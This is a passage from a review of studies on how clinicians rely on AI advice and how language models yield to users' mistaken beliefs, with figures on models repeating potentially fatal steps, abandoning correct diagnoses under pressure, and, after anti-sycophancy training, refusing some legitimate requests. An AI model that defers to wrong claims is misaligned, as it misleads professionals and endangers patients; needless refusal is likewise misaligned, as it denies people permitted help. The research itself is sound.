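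Medical training teaches doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians whether anyone had validated this one. A doctor who assumes that the tool was tested on thousands of patients could reasonably give it more weight than 60 outcomes of her own. But doctors outside a laboratory rarely see 60 outcomes in a row, each a moment after the decision, so experience is likely to correct their trust in a bad tool even more slowly there.

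### Why average accuracy can still rise

Other trials give doctors an LLM without altering its answers, so any errors in them are the model's own. Most find that the doctors do somewhat better, though the evidence is uneven.

The trial with 50 physicians mentioned earlier, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), was inconclusive. The adjusted difference was 2 points in favour of GPT-4, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the confidence interval, from −4 to 8, allows for both some benefit and some harm.

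*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) was a later trial by Goh's team, on treatment decisions. 92 physicians worked through five cases based on real patients, receiving the information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, and the estimated gain was 6.5 points. The GPT-4 group also took about two minutes longer per case and wrote longer answers, which tended to score higher. Adjusting for length cut the gain to 3.7 points.

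Some later trials found larger improvements in diagnosis, and others found none. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised senior physicians' accuracy from 58.7% to 83.3% and mid-career physicians' from 42.2% to 68.8%. The physicians saw the same 40 cases twice, so some of the gain may have come from the second look. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or the second opinion. But a randomised trial in rheumatology found that an LLM cleared by European regulators saved doctors time without making them more accurate (MedPage Today, *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?*, September 2026).

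Meta-analyses, which pool the results of multiple studies, find a small average gain. Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, combined 15 studies covering 498 physicians and found a gain of 0.20 standard deviations, enough to move an average doctor from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. Wang and colleagues found a gain of 4.9 points on combined scores for diagnosis and treatment, but from only two studies, and their predicted range for a new study ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. For non-LLM AI, mostly software that reads chest X-rays, *Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) pooled five randomised trials and found a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. That gain was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the trials.

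These gains are compatible with the damage in the planted-error experiments, because the average depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let b be the rise in a doctor's accuracy on questions the AI gets right, h the fall on questions it gets wrong, and w the share it gets wrong. Access to the AI then changes her overall accuracy by

(1 − w)b − wh

In the previous section's worked example, b is 16.25 points and h is 21 points, so one wrong answer does more harm than one right answer does good. The next table keeps b and h fixed and varies only the AI's error rate.

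| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Change in the doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2% | +15.5 points |
| 10% | +12.5 points |
| 30%, as in Dratsch's 40 test mammograms | +5.1 points |
| 50%, as in Qazi's altered cases | −2.4 points |

The doctor is equally easy to mislead in every row. The AI lowers her accuracy only when it is wrong more than about 44% of the time. Similarly, physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues improved from 70.8% to 82.6% accuracy with an LLM, even though they gave up about a third of their right answers when the LLM was wrong.

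A higher average score does not necessarily mean fewer dangerous decisions. In the treatment trial by Goh's team, the main score gave points for good decisions but did not deduct any for bad ones. A separate analysis found that 7.7% of answers from doctors with GPT-4 could have led to severe harm, compared with 7.5% from doctors without it. The AI helped doctors identify more of the right things to do but had no measurable effect on serious mistakes.

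The doctors who gain most from AI may also be the easiest to mislead. An analysis of 52 clinical studies, whose abstract appears in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, found that junior clinicians benefited more than senior ones. In the mammogram and aneurysm experiments, inexperienced readers also followed wrong suggestions most often. Trainees who use an AI tool could therefore improve most in average accuracy while also passing on the largest share of its errors.

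### What test cases cannot show

The planted error rates, 30% and 50%, are far above what a current model produces on ordinary clinical questions, so the experiments are little help in estimating how many patients AI errors harm. They can still measure how doctors respond to an error, but doctors may become less vigilant as a tool becomes more reliable, as AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, also warns. Doctors who saw three bad recommendations in an hour had more reason to be on guard than doctors who see one a month, so in this respect the experiments may understate how much doctors defer to AI.

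Researchers also choose which cases get planted errors, whereas a model's own errors tend to occur in cases that doctors find hard too. Deferring to a real error therefore reduces a doctor's accuracy less, because the doctor is more likely to have been wrong anyway, but the error is also more likely to reach the patient.

Most randomised trials use written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out. The writer of such a case has already chosen which facts to include. In a clinic, the doctor gathers the facts and chooses which to give the AI, so she can cause an error by leaving something out. She can also catch an error in ways that a written case does not allow, such as examining the patient again, ordering another test or waiting a day.

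Finally, the participants in these experiments have no patient at risk and no others waiting to be seen. Doctors might check more carefully when a mistake could kill someone. But they may also have less time, and Rohan Khera and colleagues warned in an editorial on the Jabbour experiment that time pressure is likely to compound errors from automation bias. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

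## Ways of presenting AI advice that help or hinder clinicians in catching errors

Without making the AI more accurate, developers can change how clinicians handle its advice by showing its sources, marking its confidence, laying out its reasoning, or hiding its answer until the clinician has given her own. A good design helps clinicians resist the AI's wrong answers (relative self-reliance) without making them less willing to adopt its right ones (relative AI reliance). But a clinician who becomes warier of all AI advice also rejects more of the good advice.

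### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues built CORA, a program that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, gives the most relevant passages to an LLM, and shows physicians the LLM's answer with the passages it cited. They tested it with 46 physicians working in dermatology, who each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, physicians first chose an answer on their own. They then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and kept or changed their own.

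The rise in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 70.8% to 82.6%, occurred because physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up only 23 right ones. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA than without it. But their willingness to follow CORA depended heavily on how they judged its citations. The percentages in the table's last column are calculated from the study's counts.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer after a wrong first answer | Kept a right first answer when CORA was wrong | Pass-through rate |
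|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 38 of 46 (83%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 23 of 46 (50%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) | 61 of 92 (66%) |

Physicians were more than twice as likely to adopt CORA's correct advice when a citation seemed to support it. But when CORA was wrong, they gave up 15 of 23 right answers if a citation seemed to support its advice, compared with 2 of 25 if none did. The overall pass-through rate was 66%, just below the 67% break-even point in the earlier worked example.

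Trusting the citations was reasonable. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physician raters saw support, and on 65.8% of the others. Physicians may even have been too wary when they saw no support. In those cases, CORA alone was right 50 times and the physician alone 25 times, yet physicians adopted CORA's correct answer in only 17 of the 50.

A genuine source can appear to support a wrong answer because it covers the right disease and drug without settling the question. Suppose an AI recommends doxycycline tablets for a pregnant woman with rosacea and cites a guideline that recommends doxycycline for rosacea. The guideline is real and the passage is accurate, but it does not mention pregnancy, during which doctors generally avoid the drug. A physician who only checks whether the passage matches the answer will not find the error. She has to ask whether the answer fits this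 patient, as she would have done without the AI. The reputation of the sources cannot explain the result in the CORA study, because the researchers had removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook.

The finding about wrong advice rests on only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for resistance when a citation seemed supportive runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign perceived support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. Their ratings would then partly reflect their change of mind instead of causing it. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this by pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, passages that contradict them, passages that match only the topic, or no passages. They also cite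 research in which non-experts trusted LLM answers more when given citations, even randomly chosen ones.

On this evidence, citations raise useful reliance but lower self-reliance when they appear to support a wrong answer. It is unclear how much time they add. The researchers expected the whole session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes a question, but the study had no comparison without citations. The choice of questions also favoured CORA. Its search program had rated the retrieved evidence as sufficient for fewer than half of the 4,855 available questions, and the researchers chose only from those. A tool that answered every question would often have weaker passages to cite.

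### Confidence signals

Qazi's team, whose earlier trial planted errors in GPT-4o's recommendations, tested a behavioural nudge in a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and six cases, three of them with errors. The nudge combined a reminder of the model's accuracy with colour-coded confidence signals. The reminder applies equally to every answer, so it may make physicians doubt correct ones too. The colours can direct their doubt to particular answers, but only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

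The simplest way to get a confidence signal is to ask the model for one. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues did this in *When Confidence Fails* (2026), using 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. GPT-5's stated confidence averaged 81%, and it answered 83% of the questions correctly. It gave high confidence (about 80% or more) to only a fifth of its wrong answers, whereas the older GPT-4o did so for more than four-fifths. A warning colour based on GPT-5's stated confidence would have marked most of its errors on these questions, but also some right answers.

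The signal was much less useful when none of the diagnoses or treatments on offer was right. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "insufficient information", GPT-5 chose it only 19.2% of the time, and its average confidence fell only to 69%. The test is a little unfair, since the question still contained all its information and lacked only the right option. But a doctor creates a very similar situation when she asks an AI to choose between two diagnoses and the patient has a third.

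Stated confidence also covers only what is in the answer. High confidence in every drug in a treatment plan can be justified even when the plan leaves out an essential blood test, and omissions made up most of the severe errors in the tests described earlier. Another method is to ask the same question several times and treat disagreement between the answers as a warning. This would have exposed ChatGPT's unstable meropenem doses without taking any of the doctor's time, but it cannot catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

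Even a fairly accurate indicator of an AI's certainty can mislead clinicians when it shows high confidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, describes a study in which clinicians diagnosed better overall when they could see how certain the AI was, but did worse when it was highly certain. Clinicians may treat a high certainty score, like a supportive citation, as a reason to stop checking.

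A developer could instead hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) suggests that AI for medical images should offer an opinion only when its confidence is above a chosen level. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested how clinicians respond to such a system. The researchers asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, who might need antibiotics, diuretics, steroids or some combination. On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its wrong predictions.

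For another group, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions. Their accuracy partly recovered, but they failed to give needed treatments more often than clinicians working without AI. Everyone in this group had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could mean the patient did or did not have the condition. Some may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in this illness.

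This was close to a best case, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction. A hospital would have to guess which predictions were wrong, and would miss some. Hiding bad advice keeps it from changing clinicians' right answers, but the filter also hides some good advice by mistake. In this study, that was about 11% of the hidden predictions. Clinicians have less to read, but they have to work out the hidden part without the AI's help.

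### Explanations

An explanation should help a clinician catch an error by giving her something to check. Explanations did little to counter a biased AI in the 2023 experiment by Jabbour's team, but their format matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its step-by-step reasoning, or its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

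Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's mistakes, but their figures for wrong advice only weakly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and about 31% with the brief answer.

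Part of the gain probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it did not. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But it had no significant effect on the cases where the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format. It seems to have made radiologists more likely to accept right answers but not much better at rejecting wrong ones.

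The list of five diagnoses did worst. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% of the time if the explanation was correct and 80% of the time if it was not. This is surprising because doctors are taught to write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that readers stop looking for other diagnoses because five named options look complete. The list and the step-by-step reasoning also took more reading, since each was about three times as long as the brief answer.

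Whether an explanation helps clinicians catch errors may depend on how much work it takes to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A page of fluent reasoning about a scan is therefore unlikely to help if the radiologist has to reread the whole scan to verify it.

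Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tried to make AI advice easier to check. They asked 56 medical students and doctors whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and gave them wrong AI advice on 6 of 24 images. Half the participants could open a card that named a region of the X-ray and the signs to look for there. When the advice was wrong, participants with the card looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often, and spent longer on the image. The study's main measures were eye movements, so it is better evidence that the card prompted checking than that it led people to catch errors.

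### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may never consider alternatives. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians the AI's opinion before and after they gave their own. Seventy US physicians received up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, physicians answered using their usual reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and could then revise. The system was also designed to compare the two opinions and criticise each diagnosis.

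Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Both scores were higher than the 75% that the second group reached before consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first.

Those results favour showing the advice first, but the AI alone averaged 87%, so there was usually more to gain from following it than from resisting it. The researchers planted no errors and did not measure self-reliance. In the second group, scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the AI and fell in 12, which gives some idea of the risk. The advice may also have been less useful to this group because the AI received their answers and, as described earlier, often repeated their diagnoses. A hospital could avoid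 that problem by recording the physician's answer without giving it to the AI.

Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds. For a doctor with 20 such cases a day, that would add about 20 to 30 minutes.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether making people commit to an answer before they see AI advice protects them when the advice is wrong. In Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the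 ten after that, and none of the last ten.

Participants' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and committing to an answer before seeing the AI's did not help overall. In the last block, participants who committed first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of those who committed first had stayed about as accurate as before, so they had abandoned right answers after seeing the AI's. They also became less confident in their own judgement. Only 6 of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

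The last block was unusual because the researchers had also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, and each group had only 24 people. The physicians in the CORA study had also committed to an answer first, but many still gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support the AI.

In an experiment with trainee teachers, committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced errors when that advice was misleading. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, gave them classroom scenarios and asked them to choose a teaching plan and a reason for it. When the advice was misleading, 53.5% of answers were right among those who committed first and 37.3% among those who saw the advice first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%. That difference was not statistically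 significant, but the study could not rule out that committing first made trainees modestly less likely to rely on good advice.

The trainees had to commit to a reason as well as an answer, which may explain the better result. Someone who has written down why a pupil is silent has more to compare with the AI's account than someone who has only marked a heart sound as normal. Neither study tested this explanation. Other attempts to make people think before accepting advice have also had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, but that three of them failed among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

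*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the designs that most reduced overreliance on AI were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A hospital might therefore ask doctors for their own answer before showing them the AI's only when a mistake would be serious, or in a random sample of cases. Even a sample would let the hospital measure how often its doctors abandon a correct answer after seeing the AI's advice.

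## How models respond to a professional's own mistaken belief

In most of the experiments described so far, the wrong answer came from the model or from the researchers. A professional can also prompt a wrong answer by telling the model what she mistakenly believes. If the model agrees because she said it, she may treat its agreement as independent confirmation.

Clinicians can easily include a mistaken belief in a question without noticing, because clinical questions often contain a conclusion. A newsletter from ICCN, a network of critical care professionals, gives the example of asking a chatbot to explain why a ventilator strategy is trapping air in a patient's lungs. If the strategy isn't the cause, the chatbot may still give a fluent explanation of how it could be. Because that answer matches the clinician's own view, it gives her no reason to check a reference book, as she might if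 it had surprised her.

### What the model's agreement is worth

Suppose a doctor is 60% sure that a patient's new headaches are migraine, which makes the odds 1.5 to 1. She asks a colleague, who agrees. If he is four times as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong, his agreement multiplies the odds by four. They become 6 to 1, and she should now be 86% sure.

Suppose she asks a model instead, and it agrees 90% of the time when she is right but also 60% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds that she is right by only 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. The odds become 2.25 to 1, so she should be 69% sure. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 such hunches.

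| | Hunch right | Hunch wrong | Chance that she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees | 540 | 240 | 69% |
| Model disagrees | 60 | 160 | 27% |

If she trusts the model's agreement as much as the colleague's, she will expect about 111 of the 780 hunches it agrees with to be wrong, but 240 are. The model's disagreement is much more informative and should cut her confidence in a hunch from 60% to 27%, because this model seldom disagrees with a correct one.

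### How clinicians' opinions move a model's diagnosis

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested eight models in 21 variants, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each variant worked through every case 20 times with the case alone, 20 times with an expert's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and 20 times with a flawed list. The flawed list left out the correct diagnosis and included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous. The researchers told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

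After seeing an expert clinician's list, the models shared at least three diagnoses with it in 93.5% of runs, compared with 65.8% without it. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. With that list, all 21 variants included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. After seeing a flawed list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 14 variants.

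The effect of the flawed list varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. The list omitted the correct diagnosis but included no argument against it. Models that then dropped the diagnosis failed the doctors who most needed to hear it, because those doctors had not considered it themselves.

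Models also repeated harmful advice. Clinicians had rated some steps as potentially causing severe harm and others as potentially fatal. On average, a variant repeated 41% of the potentially severe steps and 32% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in the 20 runs. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps.

The team also ran GPT-4o on 92 real submissions from Everett's trial, described in the previous section, in which 28 clinicians had given an AI their diagnoses and next steps. For the 67 submissions that the team did not class as flawed, the share of runs in which the model and the clinician had at least three diagnoses in common rose from 8.3% to 79.4% when the model was given the clinician's list. In the other 25, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis, and the effects on accuracy were similar to those in the published cases. GPT-4o was among the models in the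 study most influenced by the clinician's input, so these results are weak evidence about newer models.

Finally, Lopez and colleagues had the simulated clinician argue for the right diagnosis when the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible alternative when the model had chosen the right one. The last column, calculated from their results, estimates how much the odds that the clinician is right should rise when a model that disagreed with her switches to her diagnosis, assuming that one of them was right.

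| Model | Gave way when the clinician was right | Gave way when the clinician was wrong | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3–27.5% | 5.6–7.3% | about 4 |

When GPT-4o changes its answer to match a doctor who disagrees with it, the change is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. The same change from GPT-5 in its reasoning modes is about as strong evidence as the colleague's agreement in the example, but those modes also kept a wrong diagnosis nearly three-quarters of the time when the clinician was right.

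There is also no single safe way to phrase a challenge. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted a wrong diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, accepting the wrong diagnosis 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without them.

### Claims of expertise

Doctors often mention that they are doctors, which can make a model more likely to agree with them. Christophe, Abdul and colleagues (2026), in *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs*, added wrong suggestions to multiple-choice medical exam questions. Some suggestions began "I think the correct answer is", and others first stated that the user was a medical expert. DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy fell by 4.2 points with the plain suggestion and 19.8 points when the user claimed expertise. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell by 1.9 and 11.2 points, although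 the paper's text describes that model as resistant. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS lost only 0.3 and 1.6 points.

Some models change their answers after almost any change to the prompt, so Christophe and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score. They took the share of initially correct answers that switched to the suggested option and subtracted an estimate of the share that would have switched to it by chance. DeepSeek's score was 0.04 for the plain suggestion and 0.27 for the expert's, so most of the extra switching after the expert's suggestion was agreement rather than instability.

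The effect shrank sharply when the researchers moved the claim of expertise from the user's message to the model's background instructions, which described the model as an assistant to a medical expert. The user's message then contained only the suggestion. A hospital tool set up for doctors may therefore defer less than a general chatbot does when a doctor states her profession in the chat.

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, also found that models agree more with physicians, but at much lower rates. They ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models. In one part of the experiment, the model answered a medical question correctly and the user then contradicted it with a false claim. The models gave way to 9.0% of users who claimed to be physicians and 5.1% of those who presented themselves as laypeople. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions, to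 imitate a tool that looks up reliable sources, reduced the overall rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

More recent models may respond differently to authority. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* covers five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, and 200 invented cases. The models gave sycophantic answers 7.1% of the time overall, ranging from 2.4% to 15.3% by model. They yielded more often to users in vulnerable roles than to users with authority. The rate was highest for medical students, at 19.3%, and Ping's experiment also found more agreement with medical students than with laypeople. This is especially worrying because inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow wrong suggestions in the imaging experiments described earlier. Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4 already have successors, so these rates may not hold for the models professionals use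 in late 2026.

### Repeated challenges

A doctor who doubts an answer may challenge it more than once. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged ten models four times per conversation. The user first expressed mild confusion, then repeated a claim, then offered a personal counterexample, and finally questioned whether an AI could be trusted. The user sounded like a patient, so the results may differ for a professional. The table gives the share of first answers that each of five models kept through all four challenges.

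| Model | 897 diagnostic cases | 1,000 yes/no/maybe research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.8% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.7% | 14.3% |

On the diagnostic cases, both Claude models changed more than half their answers after the first and mildest challenge. Kim and colleagues ran the models without extended thinking and capped the length of their replies, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

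These rates are far higher than Ping's, partly because the user challenged the model four times instead of once. Kim and colleagues also counted any change of answer as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right.

A doctor might test an answer by challenging it and trusting it if the model doesn't change it. On the research questions, this would have backfired. GPT-5 initially got about 709 of the 1,000 right. After four challenges, it had kept 11.6% of its right answers and 31.6% of its wrong ones, or about 82 right and 92 wrong. The answers it kept were therefore right 47% of the time, compared with 71% before any challenge. One reason may be that models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, since a noncommittal answer is hard to argue against even when it is wrong.

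### When deferring to the professional is reasonable

A doctor who has examined the patient has information that the model doesn't. If she reports that the patient's neck is stiff, the model should reconsider a diagnosis of migraine. Even an unexplained hunch deserves some weight, because it may reflect something she noticed but didn't type. But the model is being sycophantic when it gives her opinion more weight than the evidence behind it justifies.

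Each of the three main studies handles this difference in its own way. Lopez and colleagues excluded cases that a reader could not solve from the initial presentation. They drew the clinician's supporting arguments from facts consistent with the case, so the clinician had no private knowledge of the patient. They also tested both correct and incorrect opinions, which shows whether a model can tell them apart.

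Christophe and colleagues used exam questions with settled answers, so a claim of expertise added no information about the patient. But every suggestion was wrong, so the study didn't test whether a model that resists wrong suggestions would also reject correct ones. Kim and colleagues counted any change prompted by the personal counterexample as sycophancy, though in a real consultation the counterexample might have been a good reason to reconsider. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha proposes a general test that scores models on accepting correct suggestions as well as resisting wrong ones.

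Even reasonable deference makes a model less useful as a second opinion. The doctor's 60% already includes her own judgement, so if the model gives that judgement some weight and then agrees with her, she counts it twice. In Lopez's experiment, the expert's list made the models much better at naming the correct diagnosis, but that diagnosis was already on the list. Giving weight to her view may make a model's answer more accurate but less informative to her.

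### Finance, teaching and law

There seem to be no published tests of sycophancy in which the user is a financial adviser or a teacher. The closest studies involve other kinds of users.

In finance, *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about company filings. Disputing the model's answer usually reduced accuracy only modestly. Adding information about the user's beliefs and preferences that pointed to a wrong answer reduced it much more. GPT-5.2's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 87% to 49%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 83% to 24%. GPT-5.2 acknowledged the influence of this information in only about a quarter of its answers. An adviser might have the same effect on a model just by mentioning that a client likes a particular company.

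In education, the user is usually a student. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports that the small model GPT-4.1-nano was up to 15% more accurate when a student mentioned the correct answer, and similarly less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) tested whether AI tutors would endorse a student's misconception when the student cited class notes or asked not to be told he was wrong. They accept that a tutor should follow classroom conventions, such as a teacher's choice of notation, and count only cases in which the tutor endorses or obscures a real mistake under pressure. This distinction would be harder to make if the user were a teacher, because a model might treat her mistake as a classroom convention.

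*DLawBench* (2026) describes a similar problem in law, but with the model as the lawyer and the user as the client. Models sometimes built legal arguments on the client's version of events without testing it. A human lawyer who pastes a client's account into a chatbot could get a memo with the same flaw.

### Making models less sycophantic

In 2025, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, ran an early test of remedies. According to ICCN, they asked five models to write letters telling people to avoid a brand-name drug because of new side effects and take its generic version instead. The two are the same drug, and the models could match the names, but three GPT models wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall how the two names were related, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each refused 47 of the 50 requests.

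The team also trained GPT-4o-mini and another small model on 300 examples of illogical requests. GPT-4o-mini then refused 100 out of 100 new illogical requests on other subjects, up from 12, though it gave the correct reason for only 79. After training, the two models also refused some legitimate requests, complying with only 15 and 12 out of 20. All these models are now old, but the experiment showed that a model could be sycophantic even when it had the relevant knowledge, and that training could reduce this.

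Instructions that invite disagreement have a weakness, ICCN points out, because the clinicians most likely to add them are those who already suspect they are wrong. Software could add them for everyone. Lopez and colleagues tested three prompts of this kind on three models. One put a statement of uncertainty before the clinician's reasoning, one described the user as inexperienced, and one did both. Each version restored the correct diagnoses that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash had lost when given the flawed list, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly as good. No version reduced the benefit of the expert's list.

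The prompts worked less well for the most dangerous advice. On average across the three models, the share of potentially fatal steps that a model repeated at least once fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%, and one version of the prompt made GPT-5 repeat more of them. *MedPRESS* (2026), a test in which patients press a model for unsafe advice, also found that prompting only partly solves the problem.

Another option is to run the same question many times and keep only the recommendations that appear in more than half the answers. In Lopez's study, this cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73.1% of the helpful steps from the expert's list. But the researchers used 20 runs per question, which would make each consultation more expensive. Zhao and colleagues had a second model remove the user's preferences before the question reached the main model. That raised GPT-5.2's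 accuracy from 49% to 67%, still well below its original 87%.

It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. It made GPT-5 and Qwen3 more resistant to the flawed list, but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Christophe and colleagues report that reasoning versions of Qwen3 were especially vulnerable to claims of expertise, and often reasoned their way to the expert's wrong answer. Their appendix casts doubt on that finding, because it lists identical results for these models under the plain and expert suggestions. But Ping and colleagues found a similar weakness in a reasoning version of Qwen3, which gave way to 5.1% of physicians and 0.9% of laypeople.

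Some models resist pressure well. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 19 models played an emergency doctor while a simulated patient demanded an unnecessary scan, antibiotic or opioid. Two models never gave in, while others gave in most of the time, and newer models were not consistently better. The models' instructions included the relevant guidelines, which a professional's chatbot may lack.

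### From the model's agreement to the client

Few studies follow a sycophantic answer through to what the professional tells the client. Lopez and colleagues did not measure how the models' answers affected clinicians' own decisions. The earlier experiments show that physicians often accept wrong advice, but those experiments mostly tested advice that differed from the physician's own view. The standard measures of reliance leave out cases where the physician's first answer and the advice agree, so they would miss a physician who was initially wrong and became more certain after the model agreed.

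A trial could fill this gap by asking doctors for a diagnosis and a confidence level, then randomly deciding whether to show the model that diagnosis before it answers. Researchers would record how confident the doctors were afterwards, which tests they ordered and what they told the patient. A doctor who is 69% sure of migraine might still order a scan, but at 86% she might tell the patient he doesn't need one.

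## Experiments with bankers, financial advisers and their customers

The medical experiments end with the professional's decision, so they cannot show what patients do with the advice. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) followed financial advice from an AI, through bankers, to customers of a large German savings bank. Each piece of advice was about whether to make a personal loan to a stranger who might not repay it.

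The AI was a neural network built for this task, not an LLM. The researchers trained it on about a million past loans to predict default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. It was right about 73% of the time on loans outside its training data. For each loan it gave a risk rating on a seven-step scale and a recommendation to invest or decline.

### What the bankers changed

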